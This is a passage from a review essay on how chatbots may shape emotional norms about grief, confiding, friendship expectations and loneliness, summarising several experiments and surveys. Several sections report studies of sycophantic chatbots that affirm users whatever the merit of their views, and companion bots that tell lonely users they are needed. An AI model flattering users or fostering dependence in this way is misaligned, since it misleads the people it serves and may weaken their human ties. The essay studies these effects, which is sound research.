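Asking about Dan also helps show whether a user has adopted a new standard or only feels relieved, because someone who only feels relieved after talking to a chatbot has no particular reason to change their rating for Dan.

*The Expression Regulation Scale (ERS)* asks people how they think they should express each of 64 emotions in private and in public, with people very close to them and with people not so close. The answers describe display rules, which are norms about showing emotions. To study norms about feeling them, researchers could replace "express" with "feel" and add questions about how long each emotion should last.

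After the initial ratings, the researchers would randomly assign participants to chatbots that differ in a single standard. One might treat sadness a month after a breakup as ordinary, while another, equally warm, gently questions it. Other participants would use no chatbot. Everyone would rate the stories again straight afterwards, and once more some weeks later. If A₁ and A₂ are the average ratings before and after in the group whose chatbot accepts the sadness, and B₁ and B₂ are the averages in the group whose chatbot questions it, the effect is

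E = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁).

The subtraction removes any change both groups share, such as the effect of answering the same questions twice. Comparing each chatbot group with the group without a chatbot would show which of the two chatbots had changed people's answers. A stricter version could also show participants a message from a friend who breaks the rule and record whether they ask the friend to explain, which was Hochschild's own test.

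### The same design with moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used much of this design to study a different sort of norm. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral they found events such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. They then discussed four of the events with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral conversation. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an event above the midpoint of 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

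Forty-seven people returned about two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 people had rated any of the events below the midpoint, and for them the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the control events did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

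One weakness of the design is that the persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. The control events started near the middle, so they would show little of that drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but the result would be more convincing if the chatbot's direction of argument had been randomly assigned. Views about how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted much less consistently than views about how wrong the acts were, so a chatbot that changes one judgement doesn't necessarily change related ones.

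Even so, the result makes it plausible that a short conversation can change what people think others ought to do, and that the change can last two weeks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of comforting replies, because this chatbot was trying to change minds, whereas a reply such as "Take all the time you need" only implies a rule, which the user may never notice. The researchers list emotional responses among the things nobody has yet tested this way.

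### Whether it is acceptable to confide in AI

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closest to measuring an emotional norm before and after chatbot use. For 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships, including how to set boundaries and repair strained relationships. Before and after the five days, they rated how comfortable they were with statements such as "It is acceptable for people to seek emotional support and care from AI."

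Acceptance rose on all four statements, by an average of 0.17 points for seeking advice, 0.45 for seeking care, 0.47 for having friendships with AI and 0.74 for sharing intimate information with it. These norms concern where people may take their feelings, not what they should feel. A reply such as "Have you told a friend?" conveys the same sort of norm.

Every participant used a chatbot, so the study cannot separate the chatbot's influence from the effects of answering the questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned the type of personalisation. Some participants had a chatbot with summaries of their earlier conversations, some had one with a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and the rest had one with no information about them. People whose chatbot had the conversation summaries ended up slightly less accepting of seeking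 care from AI than people whose chatbot had no information about them, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers did not correct these comparisons for the number of tests they ran, so the difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a chatbot's memory makes people more accepting of seeking care from AI.

The participants may have picked up the norm from the activity itself rather than from the chatbots' replies. People often infer their own attitudes from what they have done, so someone who has confided in a chatbot five days in a row may conclude that confiding in one is fine. A direct test would also have to separate these two explanations, which is one reason to compare two chatbots that differ only in the standard they convey.

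### Learning to see sadness

Before people can apply a feeling rule to someone, they have to decide what that person feels. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied such decisions in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people called 53 percent of all the sets sad.

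The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65 percent of new sets as sad. The network amplified a slight human bias toward "sad" because the judgements were so inconsistent. When labels are unreliable, a network can improve its predictions by choosing the more common label more often. When the same network was trained on accurate labels with a bias of three percentage points added, it reproduced a bias of three points. When it was trained on random labels with that bias, it classified every set as sad.

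A new group of 50 people judged sets of faces, saw the network's answer after each one and could then change their own. They had called 49.9 percent of sets sad before working with the network, and they called 56.3 percent sad on average while working with it. That figure rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials to 61.4 percent in the last. These figures count only the answers people gave before they saw the network's answer for that set, so people had learned the network's bias toward sad answers and were applying it to new faces.

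People who worked with human partners showed no clear shift toward answering "sad". They called 50.6 percent of sets sad beforehand and 51.5 percent with a partner, a difference well within chance. They also changed their answer in only 11 percent of disagreements, compared with 33 percent when the network disagreed. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human partners were less biased than the network and called only about 55 percent of sets sad. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups with misleading labels. People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person went from calling 50.5 percent of sets sad to 55.3 percent over the session. People who saw human answers labeled as AI went from 49.0 to 54.6 percent. So the network's influence came partly from its more consistent answers and partly from people's willingness to learn from something called AI.

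The mechanism may matter more for emotional norms than the size of the effect. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that language models give much less varied answers than people do when asked about emotional expression. If people lean only slightly towards thinking that a month of sadness is enough, and a model turns that into nearly the same answer every time, its users would be getting the kind of consistent signal that people learned from in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. But that experiment used a network that gave one of two answers about strangers' faces, so applying its result to emotional norms is a big extrapolation. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the learned bias lasts.

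Judging faces also differs from judging grief because the sets of faces had a right answer. In a companion experiment on the direction of moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate, and those who worked with a biased one became more biased. Participants noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more, although both algorithms influenced them about equally. Nobody can say which algorithm is accurate on a question such as how long Dan should be sad. A user who moves towards the chatbot's answer may be correcting an unkind belief about himself or absorbing a new one.

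### A meter that read nothing

People might be harder to sway about their own feelings than about strangers' faces. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter swung between negative and positive. The researchers told them that an algorithm was assessing their writing, but the gauge moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters.

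The mood meter moved at random, but users gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Some tested it by typing cheerful words and saw the movements they expected. Others made excuses for it, and one wrote "I did not give it enough to work with." A few seemed to think it could detect their real mood behind their words. One of them considered the writing close to neutral but got a much lower reading, and explained that it had been an emotionally hard week.

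The study is tiny, as Springer and colleagues admit. It had no comparison group, and four of the participants were people the researchers knew, who tried early versions while the team was still changing the system. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), another small study, of smartwatch users, suggests a limit to this trust. Wearers who were certain how they felt trusted themselves over the watch. But readings that suggested they were worse off still sometimes worried them, and a few people felt that a cheerful reading invalidated a bad mood.

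A label for a feeling therefore probably has the most influence on people who are unsure what they feel, which may describe many of the people who ask a chatbot about their feelings. But accepting a label is only a step towards accepting a norm. A gauge that points to "negative" only labels the mood, whereas a chatbot can add in the same sentence that the mood is excessive or has gone on too long.

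### What people expect of their friends

Emotional standards also include what people may expect from those close to them, such as how readily a friend ought to understand. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. The sycophantic AI actively affirmed the user's views and reasoning, whether or not these had merit. A neutral AI offered several perspectives without taking sides, and in two studies a challenging AI questioned what the user thought. All ran on GPT-4o.

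The researchers began by asking 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. People valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations (d = 0.77). The gap was nearly as large for esteem support, the study's term for validation and recognition of one's strengths (d = 0.64). People had no clear preference between the two for practical information.

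Next, 391 people discussed a real problem of their own with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. The sycophantic AI got higher ratings for emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73), but not for information. People had said they wanted emotional and esteem support mainly from friends and family.

Another 592 people named a confidant, discussed their problem with one of the two AIs, and then predicted how a conversation with the confidant would go. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make the confidant understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both differences were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

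To find out whether such changes build up, the researchers recruited 1,364 people for a three-week trial. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with an AI, mostly about questionable choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A fourth group had no AI. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. The gap between those two ratings was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19).

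They were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with others, so the change seems to have been in how they experienced that time.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to investigate why the sycophantic group was less satisfied. Most people feel better understood by those close to them than by a chatbot. This gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The analysis multiplies two estimates: how much the sycophantic AI narrowed the gap, and how much less satisfied people were when their gap was narrower. The product was −0.079 points, or about 41 percent of the total difference of 0.19 points. Lower satisfaction was statistically linked to how close the AI came to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives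 did, and feeling understood by the AI did not explain it by itself.

This is suggestive, but the study randomized only which AI people used, not how wide their gap was. Someone who had a disappointing fortnight with friends would probably report both less satisfaction and less understanding from them, which would produce some of the same pattern. More than half of the difference remains unexplained. A separate study of 1,099 people ruled out one possible explanation, at least after a single conversation, by finding that the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more in a conflict.

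All of these long-term effects are small. A random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, although Ibrahim and colleagues had registered it in advance. Three of their four main outcomes showed no significant difference: how understood people felt by other humans, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above average. But the trial lasted only three weeks, and its chatbots kept no record of past conversations, unlike many commercial products. A direct test of feeling rules should probably plan for effects no larger than these. It would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.20.

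In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Just under 55 percent picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that effortless understanding can raise the standard by which people judge human relationships. The results fit that reading fairly well, since participants were less satisfied even though they felt about as understood by other people as before and saw them as often. But a contrast effect could produce the same result. Friends may seem less understanding next to a chatbot even to users who don't believe friends ought to be more understanding. To distinguish a contrast from a norm, the researchers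 would have had to ask participants whether a good friend should understand straight away, and whether it is reasonable to feel hurt when a friend doesn't.

Some users say that chatbots have changed what they expect of other people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines accounts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots, quotes a user who got most of what they wanted from the chatbot and said this "has made it harder for real people to meet my expectations".

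### Whom people would rather tell

The most widely quoted figures on this subject are about preferences. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 28 days of short daily conversations with ChatGPT about personal matters, preference for talking to humans fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. The data come from a trial with OpenAI first reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The trial also measured loneliness, which the next section covers.

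Both figures are in percentage points. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account, gives the underlying numbers. The 981 participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with a human and, separately, whether they would choose an AI. They could say yes to both, so the two shares add to more than 100 percent.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose a human, before and after | Would choose an AI, before and after |
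|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% → 72.3% | 31.6% → 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 80.5% → 75.1% | 24.9% → 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% → 81.6% | 20.2% → 19.0% |

In relative terms, the share of the personal group who would choose a human fell by about an eighth, and the share who would choose an AI grew by more than a third. After a month of these conversations, far more of the group would still choose a human than an AI.

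The trial had no group without AI, but the non-personal group is a useful comparison. Its members also used ChatGPT every day, and their preferences hardly changed. Because topics were assigned at random, the topic of the conversations probably caused at least part of the shift. However, the personal group was already 11 points keener on AI at the start. The analysis adjusts for this, but such a large gap is unusual between randomly assigned groups. Well over half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are also missing from the results. If people who disliked confiding in ChatGPT were more likely to drop out, that could explain both the uneven start and some of the shift.

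Shi and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that predicted a later preference for AI. The more often ChatGPT validated a participant's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose AI afterwards, with the odds nearly doubling for each standard deviation of validation. This may not mean that users took on the norm behind the validation, because 12 of the 13 behaviours the researchers counted predicted the same shift, including how often people shared their problems. Someone who confides more gets more validation, and may have been warming to the chatbot anyway.

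Their shorter experiments give clearer evidence. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The assigned partner affected this choice regardless of participants' initial preference.

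The study's findings on judgement bear more directly on feeling rules. Before the conversation, participants expected a human to be much more judgemental than an AI, and this expectation was one of the best predictors of which they chose. Both were less judgemental than participants had expected, but the difference between expectation and experience was more than twice as large for humans. People who expect disapproval of their feelings are in effect expecting someone to enforce a feeling rule, and these participants overestimated how strictly a stranger would enforce it. Someone who takes every embarrassing feeling to a chatbot never learns that other people may be less judgemental than they expect. If this happens on a large scale, chatbots could preserve an old emotional norm without conveying a new one. This is speculation, and a stranger in a paid study may be more tolerant than a relative.

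All of this is self-reported, and nobody checked whom the participants turned to in the following weeks. But Akbulut and colleagues found something similar. After five days of advice from a chatbot, people in two of their three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts about personal issues. The exception was the group whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire, possibly because a chatbot that repeats someone's survey answers seems more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend.

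### Carrying it over to other people

A person who has adopted a feeling rule will usually apply it to others. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "norm leakage" for habits that people pick up with AI and carry into their dealings with each other. In the clearest experiment they review, by Tey and colleagues, 1,261 participants worked with GPT-4, which some believed was an AI and others believed was a person called Alex. Those who believed it was an AI gave more demanding instructions and later judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24).

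This is good evidence that behaviour towards AI can spill over. But the model was the same in both groups, so participants can't have learned the harshness from its replies. They were harsh because they thought nobody was there to offend. Gu and colleagues note that most of the evidence for spillover is short-term, and it concerns manners and cooperation more than feelings. A comparable experiment on emotional norms would test whether people who had heard from a chatbot that three weeks of crying was enough became less patient with a friend who was still crying in the fourth week.

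*Emotion Regulation and Emotion Work* quotes Hochschild's definition of a feeling rule as marking out a zone where people have permission to be free of worry, guilt or shame about what they feel. Guilt over a feeling is therefore another possible sign that someone has accepted a rule against it. The trials show that how people read faces, what they expect of friends and whom they confide in can all change after they use AI, but their reported outcomes did not include this kind of guilt. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reports that some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or pursuing relationships offline. Those users were following some rule about loyalty. They may have learned it from a chatbot that seemed hurt when they left, or brought it with them from earlier relationships with people, and accounts written afterwards can't show which.

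## What do chatbots teach about loneliness?

A woman who has just moved to a new city writes to a chatbot on Sunday evening that she has not spoken to anyone since Friday and feels lonely. The chatbot could reply that she probably misses having people around and suggest she ask a colleague to lunch. Or it could tell her that she isn't alone, because it is always there, and offer to talk for as long as she likes. Both imaginary replies are kind, but they imply different norms about loneliness.

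### A signal or a discomfort

When a chatbot suggests that a user who spent the weekend alone have lunch with someone, it treats loneliness as a signal to seek people, much as hunger is a signal to eat. By this norm, it is right for her to feel lonely until she has company. When the chatbot offers to keep talking, it treats loneliness as a discomfort that she may soothe with whatever is at hand, as she might take a painkiller for a headache. By this norm, there is nothing wrong with feeling fine by nine o'clock without having seen anyone.

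De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, define loneliness as an unpleasant state in which people have less social connection than they want. The woman could therefore become less lonely by gaining connection or by coming to want less of it. Her score on a loneliness questionnaire would improve either way, and also if she began to count the chatbot as company. Someone who holds the signal norm would welcome only a gain in human company, and could not tell from a better score alone whether that had happened.

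In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, compares chatbots to potato chips, which starving people should eat if they have nothing else but shouldn't let replace better food. Her comparison allows for both norms, since chatbots may soothe loneliness when no one else is available, but loneliness still matters as a signal in the long run. It also assumes that chatbots ease loneliness without meeting the need for human connection, which researchers can test.

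If Dunn is right, relief from a chatbot should fade quickly, and people who rely on it should see less of others and end up lonelier. If a chatbot is more like a painkiller, the relief may fade just as quickly but should do no harm later. Studies of outcomes can help decide between these predictions, but they can't show which norm chatbots convey, because that depends on what they say to lonely people.

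### What lonely users hear

De Freitas and colleagues examined 3,201 conversations from two days in 2021 and 2022 on Cleverbot, a companion app launched in 2008. They trained a language model to pick out messages that expressed loneliness, checked its choices by hand, and confirmed loneliness in 4.9 percent of the conversations. The true share of lonely users is almost certainly higher, since people seldom say they are lonely. The conversations the model picked out lasted 34 minutes on average, and the others 18.

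In one published exchange, Cleverbot told a user that they were not alone, and the user answered that they had really needed to hear it. In another, Cleverbot wrote "But I need you", and the user replied that nobody had ever needed them. Besides soothing a lonely person, Cleverbot's line offers them the feeling of mattering to someone. But in both cases the chatbot's line came first, so the examples show what prompted users to express loneliness, not how Cleverbot responded to it. Cleverbot also builds its replies from messages that earlier users typed, so any norm in "But I need you" came from people.

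*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a more recent collection of 4,664 chat sessions from 237 users of Character.AI, where people talk to characters that they or other users have created. Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3 percent of the sessions. The supplement to the 2026 journal version summarises some of these sessions. In one, a user talks about a difficult childhood and neglectful parents, and the chatbot responds with sympathy and without judgement. A language model wrote the summaries, which concentrate on what the user wanted and give little information about whether the chatbot encouraged anyone to look for human company.

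Instructions to chatbots are less direct evidence, but they show what designers think a lonely person needs. De Freitas and colleagues wanted the chatbot in their later experiments to be caring and friendly without being too enthusiastic. It checked in after a user had been silent for two minutes, for example by asking "Are you still there?" According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers there built a chatbot called Sam to act like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in. Neither description says the chatbot was told to suggest contacting other people, though the full instructions may have included this.

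Some users state the soothing norm themselves. De Freitas and colleagues collected app-store reviews, including one in which a fan of the companion app SimSimi told lonely introverts not to worry if their friends were ditching them, because SimSimi was always there. Loneliness came up in 19.5 percent of Replika's reviews but only 0.4 percent of ChatGPT's. Companion apps probably do tend to soothe lonely users, but a few lines, instructions and reviews are weak evidence of how they usually respond.

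### Fifteen minutes at a time

There is much better evidence that a companion chatbot can briefly ease loneliness. In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned online workers to different 15-minute activities and asked them before and after how lonely they felt, on a 100-point scale. The chatbot, Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before and after |
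|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 → 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 → 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 → 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 → 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 → 46.1 |

The chatbot Jessie eased loneliness about as much as another person did, but that person was a stranger, and people in the group that did nothing had to sit without a device, another person or a pet. Loneliness fell nearly half as much in the YouTube group as in the chatbot group. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, but the group was small, so the data are weak evidence that chatbots work and videos don't. The researchers also excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding the questions, though the results held when they included those people.

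In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. A formal assistant that could discuss any topic but offered no emotional responses reduced it by 2.1 points, and a chatbot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no significant difference. Participants also rated how much they felt heard, meaning that the chatbot seemed to understand them and pay attention. The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's competence did.

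This complicates the idea that chatbots should send lonely people elsewhere. If the woman in the new city gets a suggestion about lunch before she feels heard, the reply may convey the signal norm but do little to relieve her loneliness. A chatbot could presumably listen first and suggest lunch afterwards, but the experiment did not test this.

Asking people about loneliness before the chat might have exaggerated the benefit by making them think about it. De Freitas and colleagues so repeated the comparison between the companion and the limited chatbot, but measured loneliness only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.6 points among people who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had talked to the limited chatbot.

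Another part of the research lasted a week. Among the 314 people who completed all seven days with Jessie, loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a session and 30.7 after it. If that drop of about six points had lasted until the next session each time, their loneliness before sessions would have fallen by some 35 points by the seventh day. It fell by only about a point a day. Loneliness also fell by 1.4 points a day among 362 people who only filled in a short questionnaire, possibly because the daily check-in felt supportive.

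So most of the relief had worn off by the next day. Before their sessions, Jessie's users seem to have been no less lonely than the questionnaire group, which averaged 37.1 points on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion consistently reduced loneliness over the week. This is true in the sense that every session helped, but it does not mean that the relief lasted all week.

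### Two weeks to a month

Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and colleagues at UBC tested whether such relief lasts. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a first-year student they did not know, chat with Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry. By the fifteenth day, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did, although it left students in a less negative mood.

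Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words cannot explain the result. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to the chatbot, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. The experiment did not vary how much support students could give, so her explanation is still a guess. If she is right, a chatbot that promises always to be there for the user offers support but does not meet the user's need to give it. Cleverbot's "But I need you" at least invites the user to give support, although the need it expresses is not real.

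Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people in a preregistered 21-day trial either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With roughly 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

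Guingrich and Graziano found that people who most wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human. Those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. This could matter for norms, because someone who sees a chatbot as nearly human may take what it says about loneliness more seriously. But the researchers did not assign people to see it as human, so other differences between participants could explain why some reported larger effects.

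The largest of these trials, with 981 participants, is the 28-day ChatGPT study by OpenAI and MIT from the previous section. Fang and colleagues varied the topic of conversation and the mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Neither the topic nor the mode had a significant effect on these outcomes, although personal conversations shifted whom people said they would confide in.

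The trial had no group without AI, so it could not establish whether ChatGPT itself makes people lonelier. But its results cast doubt on the idea that talking about personal matters or hearing a warm voice is enough to change loneliness within a month.

Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were also more dependent on it and had more problems with their use. These levels of use and trust were not randomly assigned, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, but loneliness may also have led people to use ChatGPT more.

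### A year, and a single day

Repeated surveys can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated by the next.

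Loneliness and chatbot use seem to reinforce each other, but the evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier depends on how loneliness is measured. Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation and a broader measure of social connection. Low connection predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection. Dunn's explanation is that the broader measure captures a more stable part of people's self-image, which chatbots are unlikely to change in a few months. The link from chatbot use to isolation may also be a fluke, since the analysis was exploratory and other measures might have given different results. Folk and Dunn themselves caution against drawing strong conclusions.

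The order of events doesn't fully establish the cause either. Someone whose depression is slowly getting worse might turn to a chatbot in spring and feel more isolated by summer, but would have felt that way without the chatbot. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as moving house or becoming a parent, but could not track everything. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, adds that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

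*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses social media to combine quasi-experiments, which look for the effects of a change without randomly assigning it, with users' own perspectives. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* presents the result as a conflict between comfort now and distress later. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, stresses that the effects depend heavily on context.

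Zhang and colleagues surveyed each person only once, which makes the direction of causation even harder to establish. They questioned 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated chat histories. (Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports 244 donors, but the journal's supplement confirms 237.) Only 11.8 percent chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, yet 51.0 percent described their relationship with them in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".

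Many people may well find company in a chatbot they opened for fun. But the figure of 51 percent may have been raised by the survey's wording. The survey asked users to describe the relationship in a few keywords and gave "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, two of which count as companionship. The figure still suggests that asking people for one main purpose misses a good deal of companionship.

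Users who named companionship as their main purpose had lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48, where 0 means no association). The association was stronger among those who used the chatbots intensively or were more willing to tell them personal things. Among users in general, more self-disclosure went with slightly higher well-being, and the pattern among companionship users did not reach significance when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions instead. The well-being score averaged six questions, only one of which was about loneliness.

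Two women might complete this survey in May. One felt low after moving house in March and started talking to a chatbot in April. The other started talking to a chatbot in March, gradually stopped seeing her friends and felt low by May. Their answers could be identical, although the chatbot harmed only the second woman. A third might have an illness that keeps her at home, which lowers her mood and makes a chatbot more appealing. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using a survey taken on one day, even with more respondents.

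The survey offers some evidence that existing isolation explains part of the pattern. Users with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. In an analysis that accounted for the number of confidants, the association between companionship and well-being was only −0.22, close to the limit of statistical significance, although it also left out how intensively people used the chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship made up for having few confidants. Having few was associated with lower well-being to much the same degree whether or not people used chatbots mainly for company.

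### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, partly because they measured loneliness over different timescales. De Freitas and colleagues asked people within minutes of a conversation, Li and colleagues after two weeks, and Folk and Dunn about the previous four months. A chatbot could make people feel less lonely after each conversation without making them less lonely over the year. Dunn has found both kinds of result, and warns that feeling good in the moment is the easiest thing to test.

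The results depend just as much on what the chatbot was compared with. Jessie did better than silence and better than a program limited to sums and grammar, whereas Sam did only as well as a journal. Jessie also matched a human partner, but that partner was an anonymous online worker with 15 minutes to talk. In Li's study, students in the human group texted someone at their own university who could become a friend, and they were more likely than the chatbot group to keep up the routine after the study ended. A fellow student can therefore add to someone's human connection in a way that a stranger on a website hardly can.

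The participants differ too. Experiments mostly recruit people who were not looking for a companion chatbot and tell them to use one, while surveys of users cover people who chose to use one, often because they were already lonely. First-year students have hundreds of potential friends nearby, and Dunn thinks AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. She also thinks severely lonely people may be at greater risk of becoming more isolated, and says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help them.

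On present evidence, companion chatbots seem more like a painkiller than junk food, at least over a few weeks of moderate use. Both comparisons correctly predict relief that is real but fades quickly. But randomised trials have not shown that people assigned to a companion chatbot become lonelier or withdraw from others, and the evidence that they might over a year comes from people who chose how much to use one. This supports the soothing norm for a housebound man with nobody to call. It supports it less for the woman in the new city, because an evening with the chatbot may do her no harm but still bring her no closer to having friends there.

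A chatbot might also help her act on the signal. In another of Dunn's studies, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Inviting a colleague to lunch is usually easier, but someone who has spent the weekend alone may still welcome help with what to say first.

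## What do chatbots teach about breakups and quarrels?

Breakups and quarrels raise the question of who was at fault, which loneliness usually doesn't. The man who still cries every night might add that his girlfriend left because he is impossible to love. A chatbot could tell him that anyone would feel this way after such a loss. This is validation, which means telling users that their feeling or view is understandable or right. The chatbot could also invite reappraisal by asking whether one breakup proves that nobody could love him.

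A chatbot can validate a man's pain after a breakup by accepting it as it is, or help him reappraise it by looking for a mistake behind it. If it also validates his account of events, it will agree one night that he ruined the relationship and on an angrier night that his former partner did. A chatbot that uses reappraisal can question either account, so it may relieve him of blame or give him something to apologise for.

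### One session about an old breakup

The best evidence on using a chatbot to reappraise a breakup comes from a trial of overit, a therapy-style chatbot in a phone app. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, recruited 254 adults in the United States and Britain who had been through a breakup. They randomly assigned 121 to a single chatbot session, which typically took about 20 minutes, and the other 133 to surveys alone.

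The session had four phases. The chatbot first asked what had happened and how the user felt, and was instructed to listen for beliefs such as "I'm not good enough". In the second phase, it had to identify at least one "core limiting belief" and start weighing the evidence for and against it. It then asked "what if" questions to prompt the user to consider other explanations, and finally helped the user put into words what had changed.

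Menzel and colleagues argue that training inclines language models to agree with people, so a model that has to both validate users and challenge their beliefs tends only to validate them. Rather than rely on a single set of instructions, their app therefore made two calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every turn. One wrote the reply, with instructions for the current phase only. The other read the last three exchanges and checked whether the conversation had reached five milestones: identifying a limiting belief, challenging it, getting the user to consider another interpretation, eliciting a new insight from the user, and coming to a natural close. The phases mostly changed after a set number of turns, but the second phase could not end until the conversation had identified a limiting belief.

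Both groups started at about 35 points on a 16-question scale of breakup distress.

| Time since the session | Average fall, chatbot group | Average fall, survey group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
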